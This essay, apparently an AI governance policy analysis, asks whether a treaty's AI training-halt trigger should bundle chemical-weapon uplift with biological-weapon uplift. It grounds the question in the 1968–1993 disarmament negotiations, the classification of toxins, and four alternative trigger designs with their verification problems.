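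Bundling might also weaken the evidence, because human trials are expensive and testers would have to divide their volunteers between two subjects. A biological trial with 500 participants would have a margin of error about 30% smaller than one with 250. So far, testers have mostly put biology first. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report on the risks of several models, includes chemical risks "for comprehensive coverage". But if a chemical finding could stop training worldwide, governments would want chemical trials as thorough as the biological ones, and it would be hard to pay for both.

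### Could governments agree even on biology?

Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, thinks calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons are "disconnected from reality". He says governments would first have to see the same danger and agree that it needs a response, and that each additional participant would make agreement harder. He doubts Russia or China wants serious talks, and thinks China believes it can manage the risk without pausing development.

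Lewis does not discuss chemical weapons, but his argument suggests that adding them could make an agreement even harder to reach. Governments have seen what poison gas does, but they don't agree that AI makes gas attacks much more likely. Lewis also warns that China might enter talks to slow American progress. He says that in earlier talks on conventional weapons, it proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. A low chemical threshold could also slow American progress if American models reached it first and the agreement let other countries catch up.

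He is less convincing about the weapons themselves. He says nobody has used a biological weapon except in a salad bar and a subway car. The subway attack he apparently has in mind, in Tokyo, used sarin, a chemical weapon. He also leaves out the anthrax letters and Japan's attacks in China. He describes the American bombing of a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan in 1998 as a mistake about biological weapons, although American officials justified it by citing evidence of a chemical used to make nerve gas. These errors don't undermine his political argument, but they show how easily people confuse the two kinds of weapon.

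Lewis argues that AI doesn't change the reasons not to use a biological weapon, such as the danger that the disease will infect the attacker. That danger may deter an army, but it is less likely to deter a group like Aum Shinrikyo, whose leader wanted to hasten the end of the world.

Nathan Paxton is more hopeful about talks in *Trump-Xi Summit*, a commentary the Nuclear Threat Initiative published on the day the two presidents met in September 2026. He worries that China might feel threatened because American leaders want to keep it from sharing in American AI advantages, while prominent voices in the AI debate say the technology might end humanity. This could make China more suspicious that the United States wants biological weapons. If each country then took precautions that alarmed the other, an arms race could follow.

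Paxton does not discuss a training halt, but his argument has mixed implications for one. A halt on equal terms might reduce China's suspicion, because neither country would be pulling ahead. But announcing that an American model can help specialists make weapons could increase that suspicion, if Beijing took the announcement as proof of a new American capability. A trigger covering both chemical and biological weapons would require tests for both, so it would probably lead to more such announcements.

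### Why both problems can occur together

A single trigger for chemical and biological weapons could deter some governments from signing and cause unnecessary halts among those that do sign. The expected loss is easy to underestimate because the chemical part of the agreement adds so little.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a halt triggered only by help with biological weapons would prevent 1,000 deaths a year and has a 30% chance of adoption. The proposal would then prevent an average of 300 deaths a year. Adding chemical weapons would raise the deaths prevented by an adopted halt to 1,020 a year. But if it also reduced the chance of adoption to 29%, the average would fall to 296. A drop of about 0.6 percentage points would be enough to cancel the benefit of adding chemical weapons.

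If the word "chemical" instead attracted support and raised the chance of adoption to 31%, the average would rise to 316. Someone could therefore accept every estimate of deaths used here and still favour a bundled trigger on political grounds. Supporters of separate triggers would then need to show that the word makes governments less likely to agree, and nobody seems to have tested that.

### The case for a single trigger

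A single trigger would be simpler because diplomats could explain it in one sentence and would not have to decide whether a toxin counts as a chemical or a biological weapon. Enemark prefers precise language but accepts that vague wording may help attract signatories. For a halt, however, vague wording would only postpone the argument until somebody found that a model met the condition. Governments would then have to settle what they had meant while their companies were losing money.

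Supporters of a single trigger can also appeal to the taboo against both kinds of weapons. Kallenborn calls the system that limits nuclear, biological and chemical weapons one of the most successful arms-control efforts. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council have joined the main treaties on these weapons, while 32 states, including the United States, Russia and China, stayed out of the landmine treaty. An AI agreement that ignored chemical weapons might seem to weaken a taboo that most of the world accepts.

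The taboo against chemical weapons is a good reason to forbid AI companies from helping anyone make poison gas. It is a weaker reason to stop training because, as Enemark argues, it concerns how these weapons kill more than how many people they kill. Governments can also treat chemical and biological weapons differently without tolerating either. When its experts stopped using the phrase "weapons of mass destruction", the Carnegie Endowment (2005) stressed that this did not mean slowing the destruction of the 70,000 tons of chemical weapons that Russia and the United States still had.

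Kallenborn's defence of the shared category also depends partly on scale. He objects that the alternative label, CBRN, groups a minor acid attack with a state's chemical weapons programme or a nuclear bomb. By that reasoning, a halt trigger should depend on how much damage an attack could do, and most chemical attacks would do too little to qualify.

Chemical uplift might also be an early warning of biological uplift. A model that can explain difficult chemistry, plan a project and diagnose failed reactions may soon be able to do the same kind of work in biology. Waiting for evidence of biological uplift could be a serious mistake, because the dangerous model would already exist by then. This is probably the best argument for a single trigger, though nobody seems to have made it in print.

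Nobody has shown how well progress in chemistry predicts progress in biology, which weakens the case for using a chemical trigger as an early warning. Biological work seems to depend more on hands-on skill, so a model could be excellent at chemistry for years before it helped anybody grow a virus. A chemical finding would still justify running more biological tests at once, which would cost far less than a halt. If governments wanted more time to react, they could set the biological threshold lower.

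Many small chemical attacks could also add up, but AI would have to cause twelve more a year, each killing 1,000 people, to match Righetti's estimate of 12,000 extra deaths. Governments could tighten controls after the first few attacks, and even reconsider a halt, while a pandemic might kill millions before they could learn from it.

Some people distrust estimates that depend on rare catastrophes, and would give more weight to weapons that people actually use. Arnold and Mauroni complain that imagined AI bioweapons dominate the headlines while Russia uses the choking agent chloropicrin in Ukraine. They want policy to rely more on evidence from real incidents, and note that the US government stopped funding START's data project in 2024. Their criticism is a good argument for spending more on present chemical threats, but it doesn't support one trigger for both kinds of weapon. Someone who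 ignores the pandemic risk is left with 20 expected deaths a year in the invented example, and would have little reason to halt AI training.

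## How could the two be separated, and has it been done before?

Governments separated chemical and biological weapons in disarmament talks that began in 1968. They agreed to ban the possession of biological weapons in 1972 and of chemical weapons 21 years later. An AI agreement could separate the two in several ways, and the choice of method matters most for cases that fit neither category well, such as toxins.

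### Britain's proposal to treat biological weapons first

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of both poison gas and "bacteriological methods" in war. It did not ban making or storing them, and many countries reserved the right to use them in retaliation.

In August 1968, Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons. SIPRI's *CB Disarmament Negotiations, 1920-1970* (1971), arms-control scholar Jozef Goldblat's history of the talks, reprints the British paper. Britain said that states disagreed about whether the 1925 ban covered tear gas, and that some wanted to keep chemical weapons in case an enemy used them. It thought nobody had established that biological weapons had ever been used (Japan had in fact used them in China). It also thought reliable inspection was impossible for either weapon, so the choice on biological weapons was between an imperfect treaty and "doing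 nothing at all".

The Soviet delegate objected that reopening the subject might destroy the 1925 Protocol without replacing it. Britain had invited this objection by starting its paper with a list of the Protocol's faults. The Foreign Office official drafting the treaty later agreed that the wording had been a tactical mistake, according to a letter from the National Institute for Medical Research (1969). Supporters of separate AI triggers could make a similar mistake if they began by belittling the rules on chemical weapons.

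Other critics feared that a treaty on biological weapons alone would make chemical weapons look legitimate and speed up the chemical arms race. They argued that if either kind was to be banned first, it should be chemical weapons, because armies had used them with terrible results. Many also doubted that a second treaty, on chemical weapons, would follow. The parties to the 1963 treaty on nuclear tests had promised more talks on ending all tests, but underground tests were still going on.

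The American delegate, James Leonard, answered these objections in August 1970, according to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Ninety-First Meeting* (1970). He said that if all weapons of mass destruction had to be dealt with together, a ban on biological weapons would have to wait for a ban on nuclear ones. He also denied that countries giving up biological weapons would make more chemical ones instead, arguing that gas works immediately on a battlefield while a disease takes days.

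Leonard wanted to separate the two because biological weapons were a fairly simple problem for negotiators and chemical weapons a complicated one. He said he was not claiming that either was more dangerous. Lord Shepherd, speaking for the British government, did rank them. He told the UK Parliament that the need to deal with biological weapons was perhaps greater because of their consequences. The case for separate AI triggers rests mainly on Shepherd's reason, so the success of the 1972 treaty only partly supports that case.

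### The American decision and the Soviet reversal

In November 1969, President Nixon set separate policies for chemical and biological weapons. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) told officials to stop using the term "Chemical and Biological Warfare". The United States gave up biological weapons completely but kept its chemical weapons to deter attacks and to retaliate if deterrence failed, promising only not to use them first.

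The limited military usefulness of biological weapons was a large part of the reason. SIPRI reports that American officials thought no sensible government would answer a biological attack with a disease that took days to work. The United States therefore lost little by giving up these weapons, even if another country secretly kept some, and saw no need for inspections.

The Soviet Union and its allies wanted one treaty for chemical and biological weapons. Twelve non-aligned countries apparently did too, declaring in August 1970 that negotiators should continue to deal with the two weapons together. The Soviet Union took this as support for a single treaty, while the United States thought it allowed a series of separate steps. Argentina, which had helped to write the declaration, said it supported neither view. An AI agreement that called for "equal treatment" of the two weapons could lead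 to the same argument.

In March 1971, the Soviet Union and its allies suddenly proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. They said Western reluctance to give up chemical weapons left no prospect of a joint ban any time soon. Sweden called the new proposal a very marginal measure, since it covered weapons that armies hardly wanted. Mexico asked for a freeze on developing and producing the most lethal chemicals until governments could agree on a full ban, but the final treaty did not include the freeze.

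The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. The U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, a short history with the text of the treaty, shows that members promised to "continue negotiations in good faith" on chemical weapons. Pakistan had wanted a three-year deadline, but the treaty set none. China, which had not taken part in the talks, called the treaty a "sham" and criticised it for leaving out chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in 1997.

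### What separation gained and cost

The main gain of separating the two was an earlier ban on biological weapons. The treaty now has 189 member states, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). If negotiators had insisted on a joint treaty, they might have had no ban on either weapon until the 1990s. But keeping the two together might have put more pressure on governments to give up chemical weapons sooner.

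The critics were right that the second treaty would be slow to come. Pearson recalls in *Two Decades of Strengthening CBW Prohibitions* that the United States and the Soviet Union still had chemical weapons in their arsenals in the early 1980s. Iraq also attacked Iranians and Kurds with gas between the two treaties. But Iraq had already joined the 1925 Protocol, which banned the use of gas, and might have ignored another treaty as well.

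Separation may also have weakened the biological treaty. Goldblat (1997), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, points out that members don't have to declare what they possess or prove that they have destroyed it. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but few countries can collect the necessary evidence, and any permanent member can veto action. The Soviet Union falsely declared that it had no biological weapons. Talks on adding inspections failed in 2001.

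The chemical treaty requires declarations and routine inspections, and its members have destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they declared. Fred Mulley, the British disarmament minister, told the UK Parliament in 1969 that no advance inspection could guarantee against secret manufacture of either chemical or biological weapons. That is still strictly true, but the chemical negotiators eventually agreed on inspections that can detect much of it. Governments accepted the biological treaty quickly, partly because it required so little of them, and it is the weaker treaty even though most people consider biological weapons worse. A biological halt agreed in a hurry, without a reliable way to test models, could have the same weakness.

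### Where the comparison with AI fails

The biological ban was the easier part to agree on in 1972 because armies saw little use for biological weapons. In an AI agreement, a training halt triggered by AI help with biological weapons would be the hardest part, because it would stop a technology that governments and companies badly want. Safeguards against misuse for either weapon would require them to give up much less. Negotiators who wanted to start with the easiest part, as Leonard did, would agree on safeguards for both weapons first and argue about a halt afterwards.

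There is also less reason now to fear that separation would make chemical weapons look legitimate. The 1972 treaty left governments free to keep making poison gas, but the 1993 treaty forbids it, and a milder rule on AI help with chemical weapons wouldn't change that. An AI agreement could also require chemical safeguards from the first day, whereas the 1972 treaty only committed its parties to more talks.

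Both treaties also differ from a halt trigger because they depend on purpose. The 1972 biological treaty lets members keep dangerous agents in types and quantities justified by peaceful uses, such as making vaccines. A halt trigger depends on what a model can do, whatever its developer intended. A company that only wanted to help chemists could still meet it, so the agreement would need a measured threshold, which the 1972 treaty did without.

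### Where do toxins belong?

Toxins act like chemical weapons and don't reproduce, but people have often grouped them with biological weapons because they come from living organisms. When Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, his decision did not cover toxins, and the White House had to add them three months later.

The United States then asked Britain to include toxins in its draft treaty on biological weapons. It argued that making toxins in quantity took much the same facilities as growing bacteria, and that a synthetic copy would have the same effects as the natural poison. Experts advising the UN had classed toxins as chemical substances. Critics of the draft replied that if a biological treaty could include toxins, it could include other chemicals too.

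The Biological Weapons Convention covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production". The Chemical Weapons Convention also covers toxins, as it does any other poison meant as a weapon, and its strictest list includes two of them, ricin and saxitoxin.

This double coverage causes no problems in the treaties because both ban toxin weapons. It would cause problems in an AI agreement that halted training over biological uplift but required only safeguards for chemical uplift. If a model materially helped someone with ricin, one government could call the finding biological and demand a worldwide halt, while another could call it chemical and ask for better filters. Ricin plots are fairly common, so this dispute could arise early.

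Negotiators could classify an agent by its origin, but chemists can synthesise some toxins, and virologists can now assemble some viruses from synthetic DNA. The Soviet bloc similarly argued in 1970 that scientific advances might turn biological agents into chemical ones.

A clearer test would be whether the agent reproduces. Toxins would then count as chemical, and a virus would count as biological however it was made. This test also fits the main reason for treating biological weapons differently, because an agent that can't reproduce can't start an epidemic. The fit isn't perfect, because anthrax bacteria would count as biological even though they can't cause a pandemic.

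### Four ways to write the trigger

The four designs below all ask whether a model gives novices or experts material help, compared with the tools already available to the public.

- A *shared trigger* stops training if the help is towards a chemical or biological weapon able to kill 100 people.
- A *split response* uses the same test, but only a biological finding stops training. A chemical finding obliges the developer to put safeguards on the model.
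- A *common floor* stops training if the help is towards any attack able to kill 100,000 people, and names no weapon.
- A *contagion rule* stops training only if the help is towards an agent that can keep spreading from person to person.

The numbers are only examples. The table shows what each design would do if testers had found material help in each case.

| Help found | Shared trigger | Split response | Common floor | Contagion rule |
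|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, known nerve agent | Halt, if 100 deaths are plausible | Safeguards | No halt | No halt |
| Expert, novel chemical | Halt | Safeguards | Probably no halt | No halt |
| Novice or expert, toxin | Halt, if 100 deaths are plausible | Halt or safeguards, depending on the definition | Probably no halt | No halt |
| Novice or expert, contagious pathogen | Halt | Halt | Halt, if it is deadly enough | Halt |

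All four designs would normally stop training over a dangerous contagious pathogen. They differ mainly in how they treat the other cases.

If AI helped a novice make a known nerve agent, even the shared trigger might not lead to a halt. Aum Shinrikyo had a trained chemist, and its two best-known sarin attacks killed 7 and 13 people, so a government could reasonably say that a novice would not reach 100 deaths. Another government could respond that experts in the trial by Gupta and colleagues gave the chemical plans an 11% chance of causing at least 100 casualties. The agreement would have to state how likely 100 deaths must be to trigger a halt, and whether injuries count.

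The split response avoids that argument and places little burden on developers who keep their models on their own servers. It is much stricter for open-weight models, because users can easily remove the safeguards. A duty to keep effective safeguards on a model would in practice forbid its developer from releasing it for anyone to download. Companies and countries that rely on open-weight models would probably resist a chemical finding almost as hard as they would resist a halt.

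**An expert and a novel chemical.** Under the common floor, the answer depends on who is attacking. A private team with a few million dollars would be unlikely to kill more than thousands of people with a new agent. An air force might kill 125,000, by the 1993 estimate for a nerve-agent raid. But it could do that with existing agents, so the new chemical would not be the reason the attack passed the floor.

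The clause would need to require that the model's help make that difference. Otherwise it might cover any model useful to an air force, since even ordinary firebombs can kill that many people. Drafters worried mainly about terrorists could also limit the clause to attackers without state resources, but then it would not cover state weapons programmes, which may gain the most from AI.

Some toxins are so poisonous that a small container could in theory hold 100,000 fatal doses, though most of those doses would never reach anybody in a real attack. The common floor for a training halt would have to count likely deaths in a realistic attack rather than doses. Otherwise, training would stop over weapons that have rarely killed more than a few people.

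**A contagious pathogen.** The contagion rule has the opposite fault, because it would cover the common cold, which spreads easily but almost never kills healthy people. The rule therefore needs some minimum deadliness. If the disease in the earlier worked example killed one in 100,000 of the 6.4 billion people it infected, about 64,000 would die, which is below the common floor. If it killed one in 10,000, about 640,000 would die, well above the floor.

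Existing immunity can also stop an outbreak from growing. If somebody recreated an old strain of influenza, many people might have some protection because of their immunity to its modern relatives. A government that opposed a halt could make this argument, and it might be right.

The designs also differ on anthrax, which is not in the table. The shared trigger and the split response would both stop training over AI help with anthrax, while the contagion rule would not. The common floor would stop training if the 1993 estimates for the larger attack are right, but might not if they are ten times too high.

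### What evidence would show that a trigger had been met?

The shared trigger would require good human trials of both kinds of uplift, and a positive result in either would be enough to cause a halt. A government that wanted to avoid a halt would challenge the weaker trial, at present usually the chemical one. It could also dispute what counts as a chemical weapon. Leonard made a similar complaint about the Soviet draft in 1970, noting that chlorine is a common industrial chemical and that soldiers at Ypres had released it from ordinary industrial containers. If a model helped somebody plan such a release, governments could argue over whether it had helped with a weapon or with a crime involving a legal product.

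Under the split response, only the biological evidence would have to be strong enough to justify a halt, so testers could spend most of their money on biological tests. Exams and expert red-teaming might be enough for a chemical finding, because a mistaken one would only add safeguards. People would dispute whether toxins count as chemical or biological weapons, and whether the safeguards are good enough. For example, if a developer showed that its filters stopped most attempts, critics could reply that a determined attacker needs only one to succeed.

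The common floor requires both a human trial to measure how much the model helps and a separate estimate of how many people the attack could kill. Nobody can test the estimate, and each side could choose assumptions that suited it, for example about the weather. The parties could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on a standard city, weather and attacker's budget. Their estimates might still be wrong, but a government couldn't change the assumptions after seeing the result.

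The contagion rule could draw on good evidence about how old diseases such as smallpox spread. For these diseases, testers could measure whether a model helped people carry out harmless versions of the necessary steps, as in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Governments could dispute almost any finding about a new pathogen, because nobody could be sure in advance how well it would spread. A list of named diseases would prevent many of these disputes, but it would miss new agents and might be slow to change, like the chemical treaty's lists.

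The agreement would also need a way to settle disputes. If it copied the 1972 treaty and sent complaints to the Security Council, the United States or China could veto a finding about its own companies. Sweden suggested a better method during the talks, called "verification by challenge", in which a country under suspicion could clear itself by supplying information or inviting inspectors. In an AI agreement, any party could ask for an independent trial of another party's model, and a refusal could count as meeting the trigger. That would make it harder to hide a dangerous model. But rivals could use repeated challenges to slow each other down or learn secrets, so the agreement would have to limit challenges.

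### Should some chemical uplift still lead to a halt?

The best argument for keeping a chemical halt is that advanced AI might eventually let a small team of experts automate the large-scale production and delivery that a very deadly chemical attack needs. If such a team could kill 100,000 people with gas, it would be odd for an agreement to ignore the danger because the weapon was chemical rather than biological. A chemical halt with a threshold that high would take effect only once the danger was real.

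Including chemical weapons could make the agreement easier to accept. Countries that have suffered gas attacks, such as Iran and Iraq, might object to leaving them out, as the non-aligned countries objected to the 1971 draft. In 1970, Morocco proposed a compromise in which one treaty would cover both kinds of weapons. The biological ban would take effect at once, and the chemical ban would follow when negotiators had agreed on how to verify it. An AI agreement could likewise name both kinds but delay the halt for chemical weapons until the parties had a test they trusted for whether an AI could help make them.

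The reply is that a common floor would already cover the 100,000-death gas attack without naming chemical weapons, so a separate chemical clause would add almost no protection. It might also be hard to keep the clause's threshold high. After a gas attack that killed 500 people, voters would ask why a treaty that mentioned chemical weapons had done nothing, and governments might hurriedly lower the floor.

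That risk is real, but voters could make the same demand if the treaty had left chemical weapons out. Supporters of a high chemical floor can also argue that symbols matter in treaties, and that a clause with little practical effect is worth including if it brings more signatures. Their argument is strongest if the common floor cannot be negotiated, because the chemical clause would then be the only part of the agreement that covered a much deadlier kind of gas attack. But the clause would have to set its threshold at deaths on that scale. A clause based on toxicity, like Mexico's proposed freeze on the most lethal chemicals, would include agents that a small group could use to kill only a few people.
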